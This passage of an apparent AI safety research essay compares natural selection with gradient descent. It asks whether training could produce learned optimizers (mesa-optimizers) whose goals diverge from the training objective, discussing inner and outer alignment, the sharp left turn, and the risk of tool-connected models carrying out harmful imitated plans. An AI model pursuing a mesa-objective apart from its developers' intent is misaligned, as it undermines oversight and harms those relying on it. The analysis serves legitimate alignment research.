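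The simulated changes over time are less convincing than the end point. The simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size much earlier than fossils indicate, and the simulated *Homo habilis* brain swings between about 400 and almost 1,000 grams. An earlier analysis by other researchers, using different assumptions, concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven the increase. *Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness* reports that brain volume doesn't predict reproductive success today in a free-ranging primate, but this can't show how selection acted in the past.

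The same distinction applies to learned optimizers. A loss function scores a network's outputs, so training never rewards search as such. Search can develop without being selected for directly, but only if it improves the outputs, just as the simulated brain grew only because it led to more energy and more follicles. In the hominin model, that link depended on both hard challenges and learning that continued to bring benefits. If a network's answers stop improving after a little search, training would not favor a powerful planner, just as selection did not favor large brains in the simulated females when extra skill soon stopped helping.

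### Opponents that improve

Solitary puzzles such as Sokoban correspond to the ecological account. The designers choose the levels, and a level doesn't get harder as the network improves. Multi-agent training, in which several agents learn in the same environment, corresponds to the social account. In its most common form, self-play, a network trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

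The best-known demonstration is a game of hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them, with no reward for using objects. The teams went through six phases:

| Phase | New strategy | Problem it created for the other team |
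|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase the hiders, who run away | Running is not enough to stay hidden |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes | Seekers can't see in or enter |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb over the walls | Shelters no longer protect |
| 4 | Hiders put the ramps out of reach before building | Seekers have nothing to climb |
| 5 | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | Any loose box is a danger |
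| 6 | Hiders lock the boxes in place before building | Seekers have no box to ride |

Each team's solution created the next problem for the other, so a designer didn't have to think of the problems one by one. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, and suggest that as environments become more complex, competition may work better than other ways of training without specific instructions.

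They also tested whether the skills carried over to new tasks with the same kinds of objects, comparing the hide-and-seek agents with agents first trained on a reward for exploring and agents that started from random weights. The hide-and-seek agents learned only some of the tasks faster, and the gains were modest. Learning to build shelters in the game evidently didn't give them a general building skill.

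The strategies look planned, but Baker and colleagues didn't show that they were. As in Lange and Sprekeler's maze, long practice could have produced a trained reaction, such as "move the ramp first". An arms race between two teams takes place across training, in the outer loop, and doesn't require the agents to adapt within a game.

Self-play may even favour a fixed rule. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses each option with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, so training can settle on that strategy. Against an opponent that plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, an average gain of 0.25 per round. Training rewards a network for studying its opponent only if the network meets opponents with such weaknesses and plays each for long enough to discover and exploit them.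 Lange and Sprekeler found the same condition for learning about slot machines. Training against a varied pool of opponents is therefore more likely to produce a within-lifetime learner than training against one current copy.

The Leela Chess Zero network may have learned to look ahead as much by imitating a planner as by facing an improving opponent. It trains on games the program plays against itself, but the program uses a hand-built search in those games, and the network learns to predict the moves that the search prefers. Its ability to look ahead may therefore be weaker evidence for the effect of self-play than it seems.

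Since 2025, researchers have also applied self-play to language models in two ways. In some experiments, copies of a model play simple games against each other, such as noughts and crosses or a small version of poker. In others, a model invents coding problems and tries to solve them. A program checks the answers, and training rewards the model for inventing problems that are difficult but solvable. Researchers have reported that both methods improve scores on maths problems that were not part of the training.

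Invented problems get harder as the solver improves, as in an arms race, but each coding problem stays the same while the solver works on it, so the task is still solitary. A poker opponent reacts to a player's moves, and the player may gain by working out what the opponent believes. Better maths scores can't show whether a model has learned to work out an opponent's beliefs, because more careful reasoning would also raise them.

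### Predicting people

Language models first learn from human text, rather than from solitary problem-solving or competition. The closest biological counterpart is a cultural explanation of large brains, which *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) developed into a mathematical model. In this type of explanation, brains grew partly because there was so much to learn from others. A network trained on text likewise receives methods that people worked out over centuries, so it has less need to discover them by trial and error.

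Unlike fruit trees, text also comes from people with goals. The next line of a negotiation, a chess commentary or a murder mystery depends on what somebody is trying to achieve. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that learning to predict people could give a network goal-directed machinery of its own.

The argument is plausible, but prediction may not require search. Most people who say they are thirsty then get a drink, and a network can learn this as a simple association. When people plan in writing, the network can often predict each step from the previous ones. Search would help mainly when a person's choice is unusual and the reasoning behind it isn't written down, as when a strong chess player moves in a position nobody has reached before.

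Even a network that does search to predict such a move would not necessarily be pursuing the player's goal. A novelist writing about a bank robbery has to work out how the robbers would get past the guards, but she wants a convincing chapter, and if the story calls for the robbers to fail, she makes them fail. Similarly, a network could run a search with the objective of a person in the text, then use the result only to predict the next word. The objective would change with the text. The network would contain a search process, but not one that chooses the network's outputs by an objective of its own, as the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires.

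This distinction is less reassuring once the outputs have effects. If someone carried out each step of the robbery as the novelist wrote it, the bank would lose its money whatever she wanted. Developers connect language models to tools that run code and send messages, so a plan a model produces by imitating a determined person can be as harmful as one it pursues for itself. But changing the text may be enough to stop the imitation, whereas a stable mesa-objective would remain.

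After training a language model on text, developers usually train it further with rewards. By then the network may already represent goals and ways of reaching them, so the rewards would only have to favour using search consistently for one kind of goal, not create search from nothing. The network would have the ability before this training began, just as the birds that moved into variable habitats already had large brains. In that case, the variety of the reward-based tasks may matter less than what the network learned from text.

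### Whether the answer would change expectations for training

Biologists could settle the dispute over primates without changing much about what to expect from networks, because both sides are explaining the size of brains or brain regions rather than planning. Shultz and Dunbar point out that researchers have given standard cognitive tests to fewer than two dozen of the roughly 250 primate species.

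In the hominin model, competition and cooperation didn't favor large brains, but the reasons are largely absent from training. Competition failed because clever rivals left too little energy for growth, whereas a network that loses a game keeps the same number of weights. Cooperation made brains smaller because a female could rely on a partner who had invested more. In much self-play, a single set of weights controls every player, so no player can leave the learning to a better-trained partner. Multi-agent training could therefore produce planners even if ecological challenges explained brain size in every primate.

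Even if the social account is correct, solitary training would not necessarily be safe either, because the Sokoban networks learned to plan without an opponent. Rivals and puzzles can both create the conditions that made planning worthwhile for the simulated prey.

The dispute could matter more for which skills a planner learns. A network that plays poker has had occasion to mislead others, unlike one that has only pushed boxes. It is uncertain whether social and ecological skills stay separate. Shultz and Dunbar found that, across 68 primate genera, researchers had tended to observe deception and alliances in the same genera as tool use and innovation. They conclude that primates evolved a general flexibility that serves both social and ecological purposes. If networks resemble primates in this respect, training without other agents could also prepare a network to deal with rivals.

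Researchers could use Mugan and MacIver's chase to compare the two pressures directly. They could train one group of prey networks against the original programmed predator and another against a predator that also learns, with the same layouts and amount of practice. They could then block a route partway through a chase and see which group found a detour more often.

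## Selection of whole organisms and gradient updates to single weights

Competing with rivals and solving puzzles can both make planning useful, but evolution or training still has to produce a planner. Natural selection and gradient descent find improvements in very different ways.

When a young monkey misjudges the gap between two branches and falls to its death, its good genes are lost along with whichever gene made it a poor judge of distance. Natural selection acts only on overall results, ultimately the number of offspring each animal leaves. The harmful gene becomes rarer only because, over many generations and in many combinations with other genes, the animals that carry it leave slightly fewer offspring.

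Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates the gradient, works backwards from a network's error through each layer to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights of 2 and 1 and inputs of 1 and 3, so the output is 5. If the right answer is 4, the squared error is 1, and its slope is 2 for the first weight and 6 for the second. Gradient descent therefore lowers the second weight three times as much as the first. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of a system was responsible for a result. Backpropagation solves it for every weight from a single example, whereas selection needs many animals to identify one bad gene.

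### Estimating a gradient by trial and error

To see how much this matters, suppose a network has 1,000 weights and its score is a weighted sum of them, g₁w₁ + … + g₁₀₀₀w₁₀₀₀. The gradient is the list of numbers g₁ to g₁₀₀₀. Someone who can measure only the total score can still estimate the gradient by adding a small random number to every weight, recording how the score changes, and repeating this N times:

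estimate = average of (change in score × random numbers added)

Changes to the weights that raised the score count in favour of their direction in the gradient estimate, and changes that lowered it count against. Cosine similarity measures how closely the estimate's direction matches the true gradient's, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are the same. With N trials and d weights, it is typically about √(N / (N + d)), because each trial gives a little information about the true direction and a lot of noise in the other d − 1 directions, which averages out slowly.

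| Random trials | Typical cosine similarity with the true gradient |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 |

For a step of a given length, the improvement in this score is proportional to the cosine similarity. A step based on ten trials therefore improves the score about a tenth as much as a step along the true gradient. A network with a million weights would need a million trials to reach a cosine similarity of 0.71, but backpropagation computes the exact gradient using only a few times the computation of running the network once.

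Changing one weight at a time would give the exact gradient of this score in 1,000 trials, but only because the score has no noise. An animal's number of offspring depends heavily on luck, which natural selection makes up for by acting on many individuals. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, attributes natural selection's success to the experience of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

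### When random mutation follows the gradient

Trial and error can nevertheless take the same route as gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a very simple form of evolution with a single network. At each step, a mutation adds a random number, with standard deviation σ, to every weight. If the loss doesn't rise, the network keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by ΔU, the network keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection. When mutations are very small, the average change in a weight x per step is:

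−(βσ²/2) × slope of the loss with respect to x

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise. The average step points downhill because upward and downward mutations are equally common, but more of the harmful ones are rejected. Rejecting every mutation that raises the loss still gives an average step straight downhill, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope.

The researchers tested this strict version on networks learning to reproduce a sine wave. With 90 weights, individual evolutionary runs wandered around gradient descent's path, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. With 7,489 weights in eight hidden layers, the average of 100 runs was almost the same network as the one gradient descent produced. The two methods no longer matched when mutations were large.

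Each run is inefficient, which the average does not show. In the larger network, a typical step moves the weights about 61σ in total, of which only 0.4σ is useful on average. The useful movement adds up over many steps while the random movement partly cancels, so the method works, but slowly.

If small mutations follow the same path as gradient descent on average, a useless half-built planner that stops one process will usually stop the other too. The main difference is how long each process takes to reach that stage.

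Whitelam and colleagues' proof covers only small mutations to the weights of a single network. They note that it doesn't extend to populations whose members interact, or to mutations that change a network's structure. Animal evolution involves both, since animals mate and combine their genes, and one mutation in a gene that guides brain growth can change connections in many places at once.

### When selection finds different solutions

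Larger mutations can lead to different solutions as well as slower progress. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied an evolution strategy, which trains a network by testing many randomly altered copies and moving the weights towards the copies that did best. This improves the average score of the copies around the current weights, whereas gradient descent improves the score of a single set of weights.

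They demonstrated the difference on simple landscapes with two weights. One was a hill with a hole at its peak where the score was zero. With widely spread copies, the evolution strategy settled with its centre in the hole, because most copies landed on the high ground around it. On a ridge that narrowed as it rose, it stopped partway, while a method that followed the local slope reached the end. But when a strip with a score of zero separated the start from better ground, widely spread copies could land on the far side and pull the centre across, while the slope-following method got stuck. Adding momentum, which keeps weights moving in their recent direction, carried that method across, but also carried it over a cliff with no better ground beyond it.

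Lehman and colleagues then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using the evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients. The genetic algorithm, the closest of the three to natural selection, kept the best 5% of 12,501 networks in each generation and made mutated copies of them. All three methods reached similar scores, but when the researchers added random noise to the finished networks, those from the evolution strategy lost much less performance than the others. The genetic algorithm's networks were the most fragile, and the algorithm had needed much smaller mutations to train them at all.

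The training requirements also show the value of credit assignment. The genetic algorithm used 62.5 million attempts at walking and the evolution strategy used 1 million. TRPO used 21.5 million individual time steps, and each attempt contains many steps. The researchers caution that the units are hard to compare, but TRPO needed the least simulation.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) disputes how different the methods are in large networks. It argues that as the number of weights grows, an evolution strategy becomes equivalent to estimating slopes from random changes to the weights, and that the strategy probably succeeds only where it approximates the ordinary gradient. This doesn't explain why the walking networks it produced were more robust.

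Large mutations might help a planner evolve by skipping a half-built stage that small steps can't get past. But they would also damage any mechanism whose parts have to fit together precisely, as a sophisticated planner's might.

### Building something with two parts

Knowing the slope for every weight also doesn't help when the slopes are zero. Suppose a mechanism has two parts with strengths a and b, and its output, a × b, should be 1. The loss is (1 − ab)².

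If a and b are both 0, changing either one alone has no effect, so both slopes are 0 and gradient descent doesn't move. Small random mutations do better here because they change both at once, and half of them give a and b the same sign, which improves the loss slightly.

If a and b are both 0.1, each slope is about −0.2. Gradient descent strengthens both parts, and each makes the other more useful as it grows. Networks usually start with random weights instead of zeros, so this case is more common.

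With ten parts, each at 0.1, the slopes shrink to about two billionths and gradient descent barely moves. Mutation does no better, because even doubling all ten parts at once only raises the output from one ten-billionth to one ten-millionth. A complicated mechanism therefore needs some parts that are useful by themselves. Statistical quirks in the data made this possible for the induction heads that Gibson and colleagues studied, and even a short plan was useful to the Sokoban networks on an easy level.

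### Fitting a brain into a genome

Gradient descent sets each weight directly, but selection changes a brain only by changing the genes that guide its growth. The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. The worm figures below come from *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), and the human ones from Zador, counting two bits per letter of DNA.

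| | Roundworm *C. elegans* | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | About 100 billion |
| Most information the genome could hold | 200 million bits | 6 billion bits |
| Information needed to list every connection | 90,000 bits | 3.7 million billion bits |
| Genome compared with the list | About 2,200 times larger | About 600,000 times smaller |

A human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a wiring diagram. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. Zador calls this limit a genomic bottleneck and suggests that it favours wiring patterns that work for many purposes. He points out that the visual and auditory areas of the cortex have similar wiring.

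Hubinger and colleagues call the same thing an information funnel, and suggest that it might have selected for mesa-optimizers because, like a description-length penalty, it favours compact procedures. One of Zador's examples seems to support them. An instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible is very short, but carrying it out produces an expert. Yet he concludes that most animal behaviour is innate rather than the result of clever learning. A short genome could specify either a general learner or a compressed set of useful instincts.

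To test the effect of compression, Shuvaev and colleagues trained a large network on a task, then trained a much smaller "genomic" network to reproduce its weights. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers used it to generate a new large network, trained that further, and repeated the cycle, so the large network's weights became ones that a small genome could specify.

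| Task | Compression | Performance before any training | After full ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Classifying small photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10% on either task. In the video game BeamRider, performance before training was nearly perfect even after about 3,500-fold compression.

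The compressed networks started out better but did not learn faster. Adjusted for this head start, their learning curves on the photographs matched those of networks with random weights. Compression helped only some transfers to new tasks. A genome trained on digits made learning to recognize clothing slightly harder. A genome trained on photographs that supplied only the first layer helped a network learn to read house numbers about 1.5 times faster than copying the layer directly, but supplying the last two layers slowed learning.

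The best evidence that compression removes narrow tricks comes from a simulated cheetah rewarded for running forward. After ordinary training, it often slid along on its back or tumbled on its head. With 4.9-fold compression, it ran conventionally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed network adapted faster than an uncompressed one that had learned the tricks.

These experiments show that a small genome can specify a skilled network, as Zador thinks animal genomes do. They don't show that compression favours search, since sorting images requires no search and the researchers didn't examine how the game-playing networks chose their moves. The researchers also used gradient descent for both the large network and its genome, so they tested the bottleneck but not natural selection.

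### Changing goals and costly wiring

If a network consists of separate modules, a base optimizer can change one without disturbing the others. Biologists have proposed that changing environments favour this structure. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon reported simulations in which networks evolved under goals that changed repeatedly but always combined the same subproblems. Over many changes, the populations evolved towards regions where good solutions for each goal lay close together, and the networks there tended to be modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model to explain why such changes can also speed up evolution.

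Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modularity can evolve even when goals stay the same, if selection penalizes connections. Brains face a similar penalty because long nerve fibres take energy to build and use. The researchers evolved small networks to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right sides of an eight-pixel input. In some populations, selection favoured performance alone. In others, it also favoured less total wiring, though much more weakly.

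| Result | Performance alone | Performance and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity after 25,000 generations (higher means more separate modules) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put the left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median score | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt when "either side" became "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

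A wiring cost and changing goals together produced more modularity than either alone. The cost also helped the networks solve the task, even though it was an extra restriction. Clune and colleagues suggest that smaller networks have fewer weights to get right, and that a mutation in a modular network does less damage.

A planner might benefit from the same kind of separation, because it has to predict what each action would lead to and score the results. If a mouse in a maze needs water one day and shelter the next, only the scoring has to change. By the reasoning behind these experiments, changing goals in a stable world should favour keeping prediction and scoring apart, which would also make the network's objective easier to identify. The experiments didn't test this, because their networks recognized patterns and solved logic problems without choosing actions.

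However, changing goals don't always produce modules. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings in the simulated host–parasite arms races of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, even when only half of the target changed. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals produce modules if mutations multiply connection strengths by random numbers, but not if they add random numbers. Multiplying leaves a connection near zero almost unchanged, so weak connections stay weak. Whitelam and colleagues' mutations, which match gradient descent, add random numbers.

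Varied training also differs from goals that change over generations. Developers usually mix tasks, so one set of weights has to serve all of them at once. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes a closer match to mixed training, in which one set of genes has to produce different patterns of activity in different parts of a body. It finds that modules can evolve there even in a constant environment, because they allow new patterns to develop without disrupting the old ones.

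### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares the internals of networks that evolved through an open-ended search with those of networks trained by gradient descent to produce exactly the same image.

The trained and evolved networks produced matching outputs, but the trained networks were disorganized inside, with what the paper calls a "fractured entangled representation". The evolved networks were mostly free of this. For example, a network that draws a face might use one number to control the size of both eyes, or it might draw each eye separately with weights that also affect the mouth. Both networks could produce the same face, but only the first could easily be changed to make both eyes larger.

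If large trained models are similarly fractured, gradient descent may tend to produce many separate tricks where evolution would produce one reusable mechanism. The paper raises this as a possibility, and its evidence comes from a very simple task. The evolved and gradient-trained networks also reached the image by completely different paths, so the evolved networks might be better organized because of the intermediate images they produced rather than because evolution built them. Researchers could test this by using gradient descent to train a network on the same series of images.

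### Two predictions about planners

Better credit assignment could make learned planners either less or more likely. If gradient descent can efficiently improve thousands of narrow reactions, a network may never need a general planner. Animals could not rely on so many narrow reactions, because selection improves them slowly and a genome can't store many of them separately. But gradient descent can also coordinate changes to many parts, which blind variation would take far longer to get right, and this could make planners more likely.

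Hubinger and colleagues' toy model can show both effects if we assume that better credit assignment acts like a larger training budget and that 10 bits per situation are enough to do a task perfectly. The table uses the same illustrative numbers as before, with ten situations and a search procedure that takes 10 + x² bits to build.

| Training budget (bits) | Bits per situation without search | Best with search | Result |
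|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | Too expensive to build | No search |
| 20 | 2.0 | 3.2 | Search is better |
| 50 | 5.0 | 6.5 | Search is better |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | No advantage to search |

The prediction depends on the budget of a real training run, because the base optimizer can't build a planner with a small budget and may not need one with a large budget. It also depends on whether performance on the run's tasks has an upper limit. A network that has to win against ever better opponents may never reach such a limit.

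Good reactions seem to reduce the need for search, since Jensen and colleagues' maze network planned less as its reactions improved. But the induction heads and the Sokoban planner show that gradient descent can also coordinate parts that depend on each other. This evidence doesn't show whether selection or gradient descent produces planners more readily on the same tasks, because nobody has trained comparable networks with each method and looked for plans inside them.

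Such an experiment would also have to separate credit assignment from the genome's limited size. Most of the existing evidence combines them in only one way at a time:

| | Optimizer changes the weights directly | Optimizer changes a small genome that generates the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sokoban networks and transformers | Shuvaev and colleagues' networks |
| Selection | Clune and colleagues' networks, and Lehman and colleagues' genetic algorithm | Animals |

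Researchers could train the same network design in all four ways on small puzzles that require planning, and vary the number of different puzzles. They could then compare networks that solve equal shares of their training puzzles, using the tests from the Sokoban studies (added walls and edited plans).

If the gradient-trained networks needed a more varied set of puzzles before they planned, the likely reason would be that reacting takes less computation than planning. If only the gradient-trained networks planned, coordination would matter more, and animals would be poor evidence of how quickly training can produce a planner. If planning depended mainly on whether a small genome generated the weights, the genome would matter more than selection, and ordinary training would lack an important cause of planning in animals.

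Selection might fail to learn the puzzles at all. The genetic algorithm needed 62.5 million attempts to train a fairly small network to walk, and a puzzle where one wrong push ruins the level gives it much less information about which networks are better. The simulated chase between predator and prey would be a more practical start, because its grid is small and a prey animal that plans badly still sometimes survives.

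## Whether an animal lifetime matches an episode, a context window or a training run

Selection changes the genes that guide a brain's growth, and experience changes the connections between its neurons throughout the animal's life. Either process could be the counterpart of gradient descent, and the choice affects what we can infer from humans about trained networks.

Suppose a woman moves to Lisbon and learns Portuguese. There are three ways to describe this in the terms of machine learning:

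- Her life is an episode. Evolution is the outer loop of meta-learning, her genome corresponds to a network's weights, and learning Portuguese corresponds to what the slot-machine network does in its memory during one game.
- Her life is a context window, which is the stretch of text a language model can take into account at once. Evolution corresponds to all of the model's training, and learning Portuguese corresponds to reading a Portuguese grammar in the prompt.
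- Her life is a training run. Learning Portuguese corresponds to gradient descent, and evolution corresponds to the engineers who chose the network's design, learning rule and settings.

If an animal's lifetime corresponds to an episode or a context window, then evolution, a blind process, produced a learner inside the animals it shaped, and humans are an example of the learned optimizers that safety researchers expect from training. If a lifetime corresponds to a training run, the brain's learning corresponds to gradient descent. Evolution then shows that a search over designs can find a good learning algorithm, which is little evidence about whether gradient descent will produce a second optimizer inside the weights.

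### Contraception as two different failures

People's use of contraception is the usual example of a mesa-objective differing from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two problems that this example could illustrate. Outer alignment means giving the base optimizer an objective that matches what the designers want. Inner alignment means getting the trained model to pursue the base optimizer's objective.

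If an animal's lifetime corresponds to an episode, contraception is a failure of inner alignment, because evolution selected for offspring and produced brains that pursue other things. If a lifetime corresponds to a training run, the base objective is whatever the brain's learning reinforces, such as sweetness, warmth, sex and approval. A couple who enjoy sex and avoid pregnancy are then doing what their training rewarded, and contraception is a failure of outer alignment, because those rewards differ from reproduction.

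On the first reading, the lesson for a developer is that even a correct reward can produce a model with the wrong goal. On the second, it is that a model will pursue a reward that usually accompanies the desired result, even when the result no longer follows.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish a mesa-optimizer from the product of a meta-optimizer, a system whose task is to produce good optimizers. They leave meta-optimizers, such as a program that tunes the settings of gradient descent, out of their argument. Evolution had no such task. It selected for offspring, and brains that learn spread because learning helped animals reproduce. Humans can therefore count as mesa-optimizers even if each life resembles a training run. In that comparison, however, engineers take evolution's place, and they build learning algorithms on purpose, so it no longer describes an optimizer that nobody intended.

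### What a person inherits and what a person learns

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people learn almost everything they know after birth. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has over 100 trillion synapses, or connections between neurons. He later acknowledged that a synapse count can overstate what a brain stores, since synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing, but he thinks his conclusion holds even on very conservative assumptions.

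The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), puts the genome at three gigabytes. His figure probably differs from Zador's because he counts one byte per letter. The genome's roughly three billion letters take up three gigabytes at that rate, but 0.75 gigabytes at Zador's two bits each.

A trained language model has far more built in. By Patel's figures, Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its 70-billion-weight version takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, nearly 190 times the size of the genome. A person who took in 30,000 words a day, a figure chosen for illustration, would reach about 220 million words by the age of twenty. Llama 3 trained on roughly 70,000 times as many tokens. Words are only part of a person's experience, though, which also includes what they see, hear and touch.

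Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, estimates the total differently in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Counting only 16 waking hours a day would give about 840 million. A context window is much shorter. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026) that a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. Reading a million words at 250 a minute takes about 67 hours.

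| | Human life | Episode | Context window | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Genome of about 0.75 GB | Weights from the outer loop | Trained weights, about 140 GB for Llama 3 | Program code and random weights |
| Experience | About 840 million waking updates in 20 years | 10 to 50 steps in Lange and Sprekeler's maze | Up to about a million tokens | 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 |
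| Reward | Innate signals during life; number of offspring for selection | A score that trains the weights and that the network may also see | Only feedback written in the text | A loss or reward that developers choose |
| What remains | Genes in any offspring, and whatever other people learned | A small change to the weights | Nothing, unless a program saves it | The finished weights |

No column matches a human life in every row. The genome a life starts from contains almost no knowledge, like the starting point of a training run, but a life leaves behind little more than an episode does.

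The rewards differ too. Lange and Sprekeler's networks received the same reward that trained their weights. A person never receives a signal for reproductive success, so the brain had to evolve substitutes.

### Byrnes's case for treating the genome as code

Byrnes's argument is about how engineers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He describes an evolution-like route in which an automated outer process would search for an inner algorithm and do most of the design, so people couldn't tell how the result works. The inner algorithm would then solve problems without further help from the outer process, just as a person can work out the answer to a hard question without further evolution.

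He thinks AGI is unlikely to arise this way, and prefers to compare the genome to program code, a life to running that code, and an adult to the trained model. One of his reasons is that automated search suits algorithms that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take weeks to run and rest on a few simple principles, so he expects people to keep designing them by hand.

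A second reason is that one trial might take weeks or months if each candidate has to learn about the world from scratch. The outer search could then collect only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune some settings but not to produce a learning algorithm.

Byrnes says the comparison with evolution might work in one case, where gradient descent builds a model that already knows a great deal and can also keep learning. He doubts this will happen, because training a model to know things competes with training it to learn. Suppose developers train a model to read a biology textbook and answer questions on it. The more biology the model already knows, the less it gains by learning from the book. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to hold the textbook.

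The transformer experiments support part of this, since networks trained on a small pool of tasks memorized them. But networks trained on a large enough pool learned a general method without any constraint as tight as a genome, so task variety can partly replace the limit that a small genome places on animals.

He also argues that an inner algorithm would run slowly. A standard network mostly multiplies matrices, so to sort a list, it has to imitate sorting with matrix multiplications. He expects a program that people understand to run faster, possibly by orders of magnitude. A commenter replied that engineers can choose a network design that suits their hardware, and expected less than a tenfold slowdown for almost any useful algorithm.

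Byrnes used tree search as an example and doubted that a plain LSTM could learn it efficiently. The Sokoban results partly support both sides. The LSTM without a board-shaped memory did much worse than the DRC, whose layout suits the game, but the DRC developed a planning procedure that nobody had programmed.

### Whether reading counts as learning

Much of the discussion under Byrnes's post concerns GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Byrnes wrote that people had designed every learning algorithm anyone had heard of. A commenter objected that GPT-3 can read a 1,000-word article and then answer questions about it, which meets Byrnes's own test of reading something and understanding the subject better. Gradient descent had produced that ability. Byrnes agreed that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but did not accept that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI, partly because GPT-3's context window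 is finite.

Another commenter pointed to a 2021 project in which an automated search seemed to rediscover temporal-difference learning, a method that adjusts each prediction of future reward towards the next one. Byrnes replied that the search only filled in one formula, containing at most 104 bits of information, inside thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also made sure that temporal-difference learning was among the options.

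A third commenter defended the comparison with evolution on different grounds, arguing that training shapes the overall layout of a network, such as which parts handle vision and which handle language, much as evolution does for the brain. On this view, it doesn't matter that a brain changes its synapses during life, because future networks may learn to change their own weights.

Despite these objections, time still limits any search that has to run a whole lifetime of learning before each adjustment. Language model training avoids this limit because each stretch of text is short. GPT-3 therefore shows that gradient descent can produce a limited learner, but not that it can produce one that keeps building on what it learns for twenty years.

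### Pope's case about lost learning

Pope responds to the sharp left turn, a prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Its proponents often point out that humans transformed the world very quickly by evolutionary standards.

Pope attributes the speed to human culture, which allowed some knowledge to survive the people who learned it. Without culture, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so a species improves only as its genes slowly change. Even if each generation passes on only one part in 10,000 of what it learns, he estimates that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do (1.2 billion updates divided by 10,000 is 120,000).

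AI developers put most of their computation into one large model, and gradient descent accumulates the results in a single set of weights instead of discarding them. To repeat what happened to humans, Pope says, a developer would have to give the inner learner billions of times more optimization than the outer one and then delete the results each time.

Even if every token counted as a learning step, a current model's million-token context window would contain roughly 1/1,200 as many steps as Pope's figure for a human generation. The inner learner still gets many steps before the weights change, but the imbalance is much smaller than for humans.

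He also rejects the idea that evolution "trained" humans on the savanna and then "deployed" them in cities. People learn all their lives, so growing up in a city is a new training run on new data, not the deployment of an old model on unfamiliar inputs. He therefore thinks learning within a lifetime is a better guide than evolution to how AI systems acquire values.

That is right about much of what people learn, but some of what evolution built in doesn't adjust. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that hunger is a poor guide in a world with abundant food. Selection shaped hunger in a different environment, so hunger does fit the description Pope rejects.

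Critics of Pope have also disputed his account of animals. Young songbirds, for example, learn songs from adults, so some learning outlives the learner in other species too. Critics also object to his claim that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI, once evolution's mechanism is understood and doesn't apply. They argue that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because the mechanism is never exactly the same.

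Pope's argument is strongest on how fast AI abilities might grow. He agrees that evolution produced an inner learner, so his argument does not challenge the existence proof. It does weaken the assumption that a learned optimizer would surpass its training as suddenly as humans surpassed their genes.

### How AI researchers place language models

In conversations with Patel, Amodei, Karpathy and Sutskever have all discussed the comparison, and none of them accepts a one-to-one match. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel that he calls pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "crappy evolution". He meant that it is a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot built in. But he is wary of comparisons with animals, because models come from imitating human documents and not from evolution.

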